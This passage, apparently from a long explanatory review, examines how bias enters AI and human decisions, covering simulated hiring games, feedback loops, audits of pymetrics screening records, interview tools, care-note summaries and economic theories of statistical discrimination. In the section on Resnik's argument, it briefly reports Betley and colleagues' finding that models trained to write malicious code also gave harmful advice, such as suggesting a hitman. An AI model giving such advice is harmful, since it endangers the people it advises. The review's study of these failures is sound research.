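When success is rare, a learner has to keep trying other options. When only 10 percent of hires succeeded, the models spread the groups more evenly across jobs, although only two combinations of model and prompt had an index below that of random assignment. One was GPT-4o answering directly. When Wu and colleagues then gave it more realistic success rates, from 6 to 87 percent depending on the job, its index rose again to 0.82.

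Giving the models more information about each person also reduced separation by ethnic group. In the refugee task, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. This fits the evidence from one-off decisions that a group label matters most when a model has little other information. However, the index measures only ethnic separation, and the models may have started to sort refugees by education instead, which was just as irrelevant to success in this game.

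The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. The model earned an additional 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same village it had already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa hired in the doctors' class earned one extra point, and the fourth earned a quarter of a point. Any hire earns 0.9 points on average, so with the bonus, a hire from an untried group was worth an average of 1.9 points and a hire from a group with three previous hires was worth 1.15. With this bonus, all the models except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people did when offered the same bonus.

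Asking the model to be fair, or telling it that the town valued diversity, worked less well and less reliably. The bonus rewards even hiring directly, so its success mainly shows that models follow a measurable goal more closely than a general appeal. But when Wu and colleagues made each group suited to a different class of job, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. An employer deciding whether to use the bonus would therefore have to know beforehand whether the groups differed, which is what the model is supposed to find out.

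Bai, Griffiths and Fiske tested similar remedies on 807 people. A bonus for variety, a lower success rate, and a rule that made two of the groups unavailable most of the time all led to more varied hiring. They also reduced the differences people saw between the groups, but by less, so someone can hire more evenly and still keep much of the stereotype.

### Feedback through other people

The hiring game resembles an agent that keeps a memory of its decisions, or a system that its developers regularly retrain on its own results, more closely than it resembles a tool that scores each résumé separately and never learns who did well. Such a tool can't develop a bias in this way, and employers have to wait months to see how a new employee performs. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* nonetheless presents the game as worrying news for job applicants, since some 90 percent of companies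 already use AI in hiring.

Predictive policing, which uses records of past crime to suggest where police should patrol, is the older example of such a loop. Wu and colleagues cite 2016 work by Lum and Isaac on how repeated patrols in supposedly high-crime areas lead to disproportionate arrests of minorities, and a 2018 paper by Ensign and colleagues on "runaway feedback loops".

A feedback loop can turn a small chance difference in the records into a large one. In a simple invented case, two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded six offences in the first and five in the second. Every day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one offence there. After 30 days, the records contain 36 offences for the first district and 5 for the second, and the program looks more accurate than ever. Reports from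 residents would slow this down, because they enter the records wherever the patrol is.

A system can also learn from its own decisions through the people who use it. In a University of Washington experiment (2025), people choosing between job candidates showed little bias when they worked alone. When they saw recommendations from a biased AI, their choices followed its bias, and when the bias was severe, they agreed with about 90 percent of its picks. Having people take an implicit association test first reduced the bias by 13 percent. If an employer later trains a new model on such choices, the records will list them as human decisions, without noting that an AI recommended them.

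Glickman and Sharot found that people who had used a biased AI became more biased in their own judgements. In the Washington experiment, people followed biased recommendations, but the experiment doesn't show that they adopted the bias or that the effect lasts once the recommendations stop.

### Groups of interacting models

Because the hiring game turns out differently in each run, separate systems should develop different stereotypes. One employer's model would favour Tufas as doctors and another's would favour Wekis, so applicants rejected by one employer could try another. Applicants would lose some of this protection if the systems learned from one another.

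In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied how groups of models come to agree. In each round, two of 24 copies of a model independently chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if they chose the same letter and lost points if they didn't. Each copy was shown its last five encounters but not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the group had settled on a single letter by round 15.

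Some letters won much more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose first choices showed no statistically significant preference. Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can develop a bias that its members don't have individually. In their theoretical model, however, the group process quickly amplifies even a slight preference, so a small one that the individual tests missed could also explain the result. In either case, testing a single copy of a model would not have revealed which letter the group would settle on. "Bias" here means only a preference for one letter over another, and whether groups of models form shared stereotypes about people in the same way is a separate question.

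In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) looked for stereotypes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched more than a million posts for general claims about humans and had GPT-5.1 classify them. Of the 5,248 stereotypes about competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, 68.5 percent concerned competence, and more than three quarters of those were negative. Typical ones portrayed people as slow, unreliable or limited in their thinking.

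Agents on such a network can read and repeat each other's claims, so a stereotype could spread without any new evidence. But the agents' models also learned from human text, which contains many complaints about human failings, and Xu and colleagues could not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of that text. The share of negative judgements stayed between about 40 and 46 percent throughout, with no sign that repetition was increasing it.

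## Studies and records of systems in use

Companies rarely publish the decisions their systems make about real people. Vendors of hiring software often advertise it as fair, but *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a 2020 review by Raghavan and colleagues in which vendors frequently offered no evidence for such claims and defined bias vaguely or inconsistently. Outsiders therefore learn about these systems from patterns they notice in the output, a few field experiments, and the rare organisation that opens its records.

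### Four older cases

Google Translate used stereotyped pronouns when translating Turkish sentences about doctors and nurses into English. The English pronouns needed a gender that the Turkish sentences didn't specify, so the program chose whichever one its training text made most probable. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported similar results for Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. Since late 2018, Google has offered both feminine and masculine translations for short Turkish sentences of this kind.

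In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that Google searches for names more common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up an advertisement hinting at an arrest record. The advertiser sold access to public records and ran several versions of its text, only some of which mentioned arrests. Advertising systems learn to favour the version that people click on, so searchers' expectations may have produced the pattern. Sweeney couldn't see inside the system and did not determine the cause. The study is weak evidence about advertising today.

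Amazon abandoned its résumé scorer, which had learned from mostly male applications, so that case can't show what such a tool does over years of use.

The best-documented of these cases did not involve a stereotype. US hospitals used scores from a commercial program to decide which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program didn't use race. Its designers had it predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Those predictions were accurate, but cost was the wrong target because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers and the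 manufacturer then tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 percent.

### Hiring games at 156 employers

The largest set of hiring records comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

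Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust, planning and processing speed. To build a model for a job, pymetrics collected the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the client. It then trained the model to tell these employees apart from random people in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. On average, the models rejected 42 percent of applications. Positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, so employers were unlikely to look at the rejected ones.

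The games don't reveal an applicant's name, college or hobbies, but the way people play can still be a proxy for ethnicity. If one ethnic group dominates the staff and its members tend to play slightly differently, the model may favour that group. pymetrics knew of this risk and tried to remove bias from each model. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid large gaps between groups.

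### The four-fifths rule

To judge whether a gap is large, Bommasani and colleagues used the standard of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. It starts with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 fails the "four-fifths" rule of thumb. Small numbers of applicants can produce a low ratio by chance, so the researchers also required the gap to be statistically significant. If s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together, the test calculates:

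z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the model treated both groups alike, a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. A position that fails both tests has what US guidelines call adverse impact.

Suppose a model recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 220 of 400 white ones. The rates are 40 and 55 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.73. The model recommends 52 percent of all applicants, and z is −0.15 / 0.056, or about −2.7, so the position has adverse impact. If the model recommends 12 of 30 Black applicants and 66 of 120 white ones, the rates and the ratio are the same, but z is only about −1.5. The test can therefore fail to detect the same disparity in a job with few applicants.

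### How pooling hides disparities

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined the applications for all positions and found no gap large enough to attract scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they did this. The models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was about 0.90.

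However, the US guidelines concern individual jobs, and a combined figure can look perfect while every job in it fails. In this invented example, 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.00 |

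Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, a difference that an average across all jobs would hide.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6 percent. These positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 percent of positions and 14.7 percent of applications. If the models had selected Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended about 41,000 more of their applications.

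Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms. The 10.6 percent figure includes a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 percent; without it, the figure would be 17.6 percent. Comparing each group with whichever group did best can also exaggerate gaps, much as it did in the first version of AgentFairBench. But there were about as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants, and the same test, applied to nearly as many positions, found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in only 6 of 748, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 82.

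The disparities against Black applicants were more common in some kinds of work than in others:

| Type of job | Positions tested | Share with adverse impact against Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 16.7% |
| Management | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 13.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 7.3% |
| Sales | 64 | 3.1% |

More than half of the positions tested had no occupational code, so this is only a partial picture. Differences by gender were much rarer. The researchers found adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

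The combined ratio of 0.90 in the pymetrics records looks acceptable mainly because the many positions without a large gap dilute the ones that have one. Few large gaps cancel out as they do in the two-job example, because only 4 of the 877 positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Applicants to the 82 positions face the same gap whether other positions dilute it or cancel it out in the combined ratio.

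*Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the job-matching service of Barcelona's city council, using about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Software and the service's analysts each do part of the matching, and employers make the final choice. The audit divided this process into seven stages and found that men and women did about equally well overall, but that there were substantial gaps at particular stages. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the overall figures also hid disparities related to salary and age.

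Gaps at separate stages can add up as well as cancel out. If women passed each of seven stages at 97 percent of the men's rate, hardly anyone would notice the gap at any one stage, but women would pass all seven at 81 percent of the men's rate. An audit of the software alone would miss most of that combined gap.

### Rejected by every model

Researchers can also use the pymetrics records to follow one person across several applications. In the simulated hiring by ten language models, post-training made the same applicant more likely to be rejected almost everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues found systemic rejection among real applicants too. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of those who applied for ten.

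If every model independently turned down 42 percent of applicants, about 3 percent of people would fail all four times, and about one in 6,000 would fail all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, the share of people who failed every time was higher than chance predicted. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent who failed all ten represents about 21 people. The figures for fewer applications rest on far more data.

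Part of the explanation is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications for nearly a year. The 1,746 positions also shared only 555 models. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant would get the same score at each, although few people applied to two such employers.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. They cite the correspondence experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters on large US employers, in which the rate of systemic rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues used invented résumés designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent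 recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same people. Without a measure of ability, the records can't be used to determine how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

Applying for more positions would have helped, but 84 percent of applicants applied for only one. When pymetrics ran the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But to reduce the risk of being rejected for every position to below 0.1 percent, people would have had to apply for about 25 positions of the kind they might realistically choose, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

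### What the pymetrics records leave open

A model can fail the four-fifths rule without having learned a stereotype. The game results might differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the job, or the 50 employees might have come mostly from one group. The games might also have measured something useful at which the applicants from one group happened to do worse. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how well the people hired later performed, so they could not check whether the scores predicted good work. The records show a disparity, but not what Caliskan and colleagues call a prejudiced action.

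Only 40 percent of applicants chose to state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to be too low, because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did so. They also don't know whom the employers hired. Pymetrics' models learned from game results, so they aren't evidence of whether the associations that language models learn from web text harm applicants in practice.

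Adverse impact appeared even though the vendor had tried to prevent it. A plausible reason is that a model can be balanced for the people in a test database but not for those who apply for a particular job. If so, checking a model before release is not enough, and vendors or employers would have to monitor its decisions about actual applicants.

### Language models in job interviews

Field evidence on language models is more recent, and some of it favours the models. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Most applicants were invited to record answers to five standard questions. A commercial tool and four professional recruiters then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies were using the tool's platform at the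 time.

The tool transcribes each recording and processes the text with a language model built on RoBERTa. A second program, trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated, converts the model's output into scores for skills such as communication and adaptability. The table shows the average scores in standard deviations, with 0 as the average for the job.

| Applicants | Tool | Recruiters |
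|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Men | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| White and Asian applicants | −0.06 | 0.06 |

Shortlists based on the tool's scores would have contained over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' lists, and over 7 points more applicants from under-represented minorities. The tool was built on RoBERTa, one of the models in which Hofmann and colleagues found harsh stereotypes about speakers of African American English. Those stereotypes were a poor guide to the tool's results, perhaps because further training on expert ratings made them irrelevant to the scores, or because the applicants did not use the dialect in their interviews.

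The experiment doesn't show whether the scores differed because the tool and the recruiters judged differently or because they had different material to judge. The tool read transcripts, while the recruiters heard the applicants' voices and, in the video interviews, saw their faces. Recruiters who had only the transcripts might also have scored women and minorities higher. The higher scores for women also don't prove that the tool was fairer, because nobody knows what the correct scores were.

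Avery and colleagues tried to settle this by looking up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or held a senior one. This supports the tool, but employers decide who gets a job, and many use the same platform. If some of them relied on the tool's scores, those scores would partly have helped bring about the outcomes they predicted.

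The recorded format also affected who stayed in the applicant pool before anyone scored an answer. Of the applicants who only had to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so, while 40 percent of those asked to record an interview completed it. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. An employer could therefore lose some women through the interview format and gain some through the scoring, but an audit of the scores alone would show only the gain.

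Language models can also conduct job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that covered some 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made every hiring decision (ERE, *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study*, 2025). Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive.

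Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants interviewed by the AI were also half as likely to report gender discrimination. That figure comes from a survey of how applicants felt about the process, and doesn't show whether men and women with equal ability had equal chances. The AI in this experiment gathered information and people made the judgements, so it had less opportunity to act on a stereotype than a system that scores applicants.

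### Chatbots and care notes

Outside hiring, most evidence on language models comes from tests rather than records of their use. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examines whether the chatbot answers people differently when their names suggest a different gender or ethnic group. The company compared six models on 66 tasks and found several subtle but systematic differences. The study mainly covers English and common US names, and a name is only one of the things a user might reveal over months of conversation.

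In social work, the use of AI has spread faster than evidence about it. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), from LSE, reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. LSE researchers had Google's Gemma generate and summarise case notes and found that it played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's, using words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. A summary that makes someone sound healthier could lead to less care, even though the model doesn't make the decision. However, the researchers tested only one model, which a given council may not use.

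The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how councils use AI to transcribe and write up conversations with the people they support. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Many social workers welcomed the time they saved. But the institute warned that risks including bias "aren't being fully assessed or mitigated", as Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports. Interviews can show how staff use the tools, but showing whether Gemma's bias also appears in real case files would require comparing notes on men and women with similar needs.

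## Is this a problem of AI or of all learning from data?

When Google's Gemma played down women's health problems in case notes, it may have repeated a pattern it learned from text that people wrote. This could be a fault of the technology, or it could happen to anyone who learns from the same records. Handing the work back to people would help if the technology is at fault, but much less if they learned from the same records.

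### Why every learner needs assumptions

Suppose a learner knows whether each past employee had a degree, whether they had experience and whether they had a reference. That makes eight possible kinds of employee. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that predict success or failure for each kind. If the learner has seen how six of the eight kinds turned out, four of the 256 rules fit what it has seen. For either of the remaining kinds, two of those four rules predict success and two predict failure, so the data give no reason to choose one prediction over the other.

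To make any prediction, a learner must favour some rules before it sees the data, such as simple rules or rules that treat similar people alike. Computer scientists call this preference inductive bias. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no program can generalise without it, and the same argument applies to people.

But a learner doesn't need an assumption about women or Black people. A preference for simple rules is harmless in itself and leads to a stereotype only if the records contain one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that even an unbiased algorithm will produce bias from any data, because "bias is the regularities discovered". The program then uses those regularities as prior information in the next case. So a stereotype is inevitable only if the records contain it and the learner can't tell it apart from the regularities it needs.

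### "Bias is meaning"

The same draft makes the bolder claim that "bias is meaning". *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post announcing the draft, concludes that removing bias from a model "necessarily harms meaning".

In a comment on the post, Hal Daumé III objected that being male is not part of what "doctor" means, even if the two are correlated. If the researchers defined meaning so that it included such correlations, "bias is meaning" would be true by definition and no experiment could have shown it. Bryson replied that the phrase might go too far. She was using "meaning" to refer to the expectations people have about a word's use.

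That definition is coherent, and she points out that search engines work on much the same principle. But the definition weakens the conclusion. Someone who has mostly heard "nurse" with "she" will expect "she", yet easily understands "my brother is a nurse". Without that expectation, a reader would be somewhat worse at predicting text but hardly any worse at understanding it.

The historian Ben Schmidt made a related objection in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016). He argues that the draft too easily treats closeness in a vector space as meaning. An embedding could show that meaning contains bias only if it represented meaning correctly, and the experiments don't establish that it does.

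According to another comment on the Princeton post, an article that attacks the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it in an embedding, because the words still occur together, whereas a human reader would understand the criticism. This applies less clearly to today's language models, which take in whole sentences.

### Whether people learn prejudice from language

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also suggest that people may absorb prejudice simply by learning to speak. They don't expect this to be the right explanation in most cases, but they offer it as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that researchers should rule out before turning to a more complicated one. For example, before blaming a manager's unfair decision on hostility or company policy, a researcher would have to show that the manager hadn't just reproduced patterns absorbed with the language.

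Schmidt replies that finding bias in language does not show that language causes it. People who are already prejudiced will write prejudiced sentences, so the embedding would look the same whether or not their prejudice came from language. He also thinks the proposal relies on a strong version of the idea that language determines how people see the world, while linguists tend to hold a milder version. Bryson partly agrees. She writes that the work shows only that children could learn prejudice from word use, though she thinks this possibility makes it more likely that they do.

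It's uncertain whether people could learn stereotypes from language the way the embedding did. The embedding came from 840 billion tokens, and a child who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 77,000 years to hear that many. Daumé also doubted that web pages resemble the speech people grow up with. Children learn words from far fewer examples than programs do, so the difference in scale doesn't rule this out. But language can't be the only source of stereotypes, because people in the hiring game formed them about invented villages from the results of their own choices.

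### Resnik's case against language models

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that the problem lies in the design of these systems. Models learn to predict text that reflects its writers' thinking, including their prejudices, so a model that leaves the prejudices out will predict that text less well.

Suppose that in the training text "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times out of ten, and "he" follows it once. For each word, the training software penalises the model by −log₂ of the probability the model gave that word. A model that gives "she" 90 percent and "he" 10 percent has an average penalty of 0.47, while one that gives each of them 50 percent has a penalty of 1. Training reduces the average penalty, so it moves the second model towards the stereotype.

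Resnik compares three true statements about nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress on a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two are facts about the present. The statement about blue clothes is harmless, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. A language model learns all three as patterns of words, and Resnik argues that nothing in its training lets it distinguish between them.

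Resnik does not expect post-training to solve this either. Developers limit how far human feedback can move a model from its original state, because a model that moves too far may produce gibberish that still gets high ratings. The feedback also comes from fairly few people, who have their own biases. Norms change too. Wearing glasses, for instance, carried a stigma during the Great Depression. Resnik compares the effort to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else.

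Resnik gives two answers to the objection that people are biased too. First, the bias of a language model results from its design, and designs can be changed. Second, people have long experience of human prejudice and know roughly what to expect. Many Black parents in the United States, for example, prepare their children for encounters with the police. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, which can react to training in unexpected ways. Resnik cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code and found that the models also gave harmful advice on unrelated matters, such as suggesting that a user fed up with her husband could hire a hitman.

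The argument's weakest point, which Resnik concedes, is that it doesn't prove that models fail to draw the distinction. People write a great deal about which generalisations are unfair, so the information is in the training text, and models can usually recognise a stereotype when asked about it directly. Resnik responds that such answers don't show what a model does in other contexts. The dialect experiments support that, but they also suggest that models can draw the distinction and don't apply it consistently. Post-training also brought two models' racial preferences close to neutral in Bone and colleagues' hiring test. It is therefore too strong to say that stereotypes inevitably affect models' decisions.

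The argument also applies to any learner, human or machine, that has only patterns of words to go on and succeeds by reproducing them. Someone who knew about nurses only from reading would have the same difficulty, but most people also meet nurses and get corrected when they assume too much.

### Two applicants with the same score

Long before these systems existed, economists described how an employer with no hostility towards anyone could treat equally promising applicants differently. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) begins with a traveller in a strange town deciding whether to eat at the hotel. If the traveller believes that hotel restaurants are usually worse, and finding out about this one would take too long, it makes sense to eat elsewhere, even though this hotel may serve excellent food. An employer who knows little about individual applicants may likewise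 use race or sex as a stand-in for the missing information. Treating individuals according to the real or believed average of their group is called statistical discrimination.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the calculation in its simplest form. A test measures an applicant's skill with some random error, and the employer wants the best estimate of the true skill:

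predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

γ = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance of test error)

The weight γ measures how reliable the test is. For a perfect test, γ would be 1 and the group average would have no effect.

Suppose that γ is 0.6 and two applicants both score 60. One comes from a group with an average of 50, the other from a group with an average of 40. The predictions are:

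0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56

0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52

If the employer hires everyone with a prediction of at least 54, one applicant gets the job and the other doesn't, although their scores are the same. The predictions differ because an unusually high score is probably partly luck. A score of 60 is further above the average in the lower-scoring group, so the calculation attributes more of it to luck. Someone from that group needs a score of 63.3 to be hired, and someone from the other group needs 56.7.

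A better test would almost eliminate the gap. If γ were 0.9, the predictions would be 59 and 58, and both applicants would get the job. This may help explain why group labels tend to influence language models less when an application contains clear evidence of merit.

Equal averages do not guarantee equal predictions either. If both groups average 50 but the test has a weight of 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, members of the two groups who score 70 get predictions of 62 and 58. A less reliable test lowers the predictions for a group's strongest members and raises them for its weakest. Aigner and Cain considered this the more realistic case, since researchers had found that a US college entrance test predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones.

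Aigner and Cain define economic discrimination against a group as average pay that is out of proportion to the group's average productivity. By that definition, an employer who uses correct group averages to judge individuals doesn't discriminate against either group, because the errors about individuals balance out. Phelps was less forgiving: "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." We can't tell from the calculation alone whether it is wrong to act on a true average.

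### When the lower average comes from unfair records

Now suppose the two groups are equally skilled, with a true average of 50, but past managers rated everyone in one group 10 points too low. An employer who takes that group's average from the ratings will use 40 instead of 50. The formula then gives 52 for an applicant when the best prediction is 56. The employer calculates correctly and has nothing against the applicant, but repeats the managers' error and turns down someone who should have been hired.

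A program trained to predict the ratings themselves would do worse. If the test scores are fair, the program will find that people from the underrated group get ratings 10 points lower than others with the same score, so it will predict 46 for this applicant. If its developers check it against more ratings from the same managers, the prediction will look accurate.

A learner can, however, correct for unfair descriptions of applicants if the records of how the applicants later did are fair. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm that has data on race and later college grades can detect that these students do better than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. It can't do this without data on race. The correction is also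 impossible when the outcomes themselves are unfair, because the learner has nothing to compare them with.

Aigner and Cain thought that false beliefs about groups would not last in a competitive market. An employer who overpaid one group because of a mistaken belief would lose ground to rivals who knew better. But they noted in a footnote that the mistake could survive if all current and potential employers made it. That must have seemed unlikely in 1977, but it is easier to imagine if most employers get their predictions from a few similar models.

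Discrimination can also make the beliefs behind it come true. Phelps notes that an employer may believe a group is less qualified because its members grew up facing prejudice, in which case the discrimination perpetuates itself. The records will then show a real difference, and neither a person nor a program can tell from the figures alone that past treatment caused it.

### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

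Phelps's employer uses averages correctly, but many stereotypes are far from the average. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this through the way people recall information. When people think about a group, the first traits that come to mind are those that distinguish it most from other groups, even if few members have them. A trait's pull depends on this ratio:

representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

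In an invented example, 10 percent of one group have red hair, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Red hair is five times as common in the group as outside it, while other colours are slightly less common, with a ratio of 90/98, or 0.92. Red hair comes to mind first when people think of the group, and they overestimate how common it is, although nine out of ten members don't have it. In the same way, Americans think of Floridians as elderly, but only about 17 percent of Florida's residents are. Florida does have a larger share of elderly people than the rest of the country, but knowing this is little help in guessing any one resident's age.

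Bordalo and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a group depend on what it is compared with. They showed participants one group of everyday objects next to a second group, and changed only the second. Beliefs about the first group shifted towards whatever now distinguished it. In US survey data, people also exaggerated the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions, most of all where the ratio between the shares of each party holding an opinion was most extreme.

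People don't always exaggerate the differences between groups, however. Many studies have found people's beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, while others have found that people overstate or understate the differences. The evidence of exaggeration is clearer for age and politics.

Unlike people, who exaggerate because of what comes to mind, a language model may exaggerate because of how its designers have it turn probabilities into answers. Even if its probabilities match the text exactly, always giving the most likely answer turns a 60 percent tendency in the text into a 100 percent tendency in its output. Google Translate did something like this in 2016 when it had to choose between "he" and "she". A program can also inherit people's exaggerations from the text. Garg and colleagues' finding that embeddings follow stereotypes more closely than they follow employment figures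 is consistent with this.

### Where human and machine bias come from

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same program can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, the designers of a program that allocates healthcare might deliberately train it on data that differ from the present population, so that it doesn't preserve an injustice.

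Danks and London list five sources of algorithmic bias. It isn't hard to think of human counterparts:

| Source | In a program | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A self-driving car meant for the whole United States learns only from Pittsburgh's roads | A manager has only ever worked with men |
| Focus | A program uses information that the law forbids for that decision | A recruiter takes a pregnancy into account |
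| Processing | A designer picks a method that is slightly off on average but more stable with little data | A doctor relies on a rule of thumb |
| Transfer | A self-driving car made for American roads operates in Britain | An American tourist drives in Britain |
| Interpretation | A user misunderstands what a score measures | An employer reads "quiet" in a reference as "weak" |

Johnson (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias in both people and programs can emerge from seemingly harmless patterns of information processing, which makes it hard to notice or evaluate. If most past employees were men, a recruiter or program that looks for applicants similar to them will favour men, even without any rule about women.

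AI systems and people acquire bias in similar ways, but the consequences may differ. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that a company can switch off a program's learning once the program is in use, after which it may apply old associations for years without anyone reviewing them. They compare this with the overpasses of the New York planner Robert Moses, who reportedly built some of them too low for buses to keep Black residents away from the beaches. However, people also keep associations for a long time, such as those about the left hand, and a developer can replace a model for all its users at once, so whether a model becomes outdated depends largely on whether someone maintains it.

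The same researchers thought that prejudice could do more damage in a machine than in a child, because a child also gets moral instruction and sees how other people behave. The difference was clear in 2016, because word embeddings had no such instruction. Language models now get something similar from post-training, and their training text contains plenty of moral argument. The remaining difference is in how well the instruction works outside the situations it covers. Models that answer politely about race may still judge people by their dialect, but people's stated views and IAT scores can differ too, so this difference is also one of degree.

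The scale at which AI is used matters more. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one firm, while a single model can judge applicants to thousands of firms. Even different models may reject the same people. Human prejudices are often widely shared too, but people have different experiences and vary in how much they act on their prejudices. Copies of a program with the same settings don't differ in these ways.

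Developers also make choices for a program that no one makes for a person. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the program that scores applicants from the program that learns how to score them. People decide which outcome the learning program should predict, what information it gets and which past cases it learns from. Kleinberg and colleagues call these human choices the "Achilles' heel" of algorithms. For example, the developers of the hospital program chose to have it predict costs instead of illness.

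This is a reason to be careful with the claim that all learning is biased. If we took it as the whole explanation, nobody would be responsible for a particular system. Schmidt thinks the 2016 draft comes close to this when it leaves decisions about prejudice to ethicists and other experts. He writes that it doesn't take an ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine shouldn't be sexist, and that telling engineers to consult one first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing.

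### Decisions that can be run again

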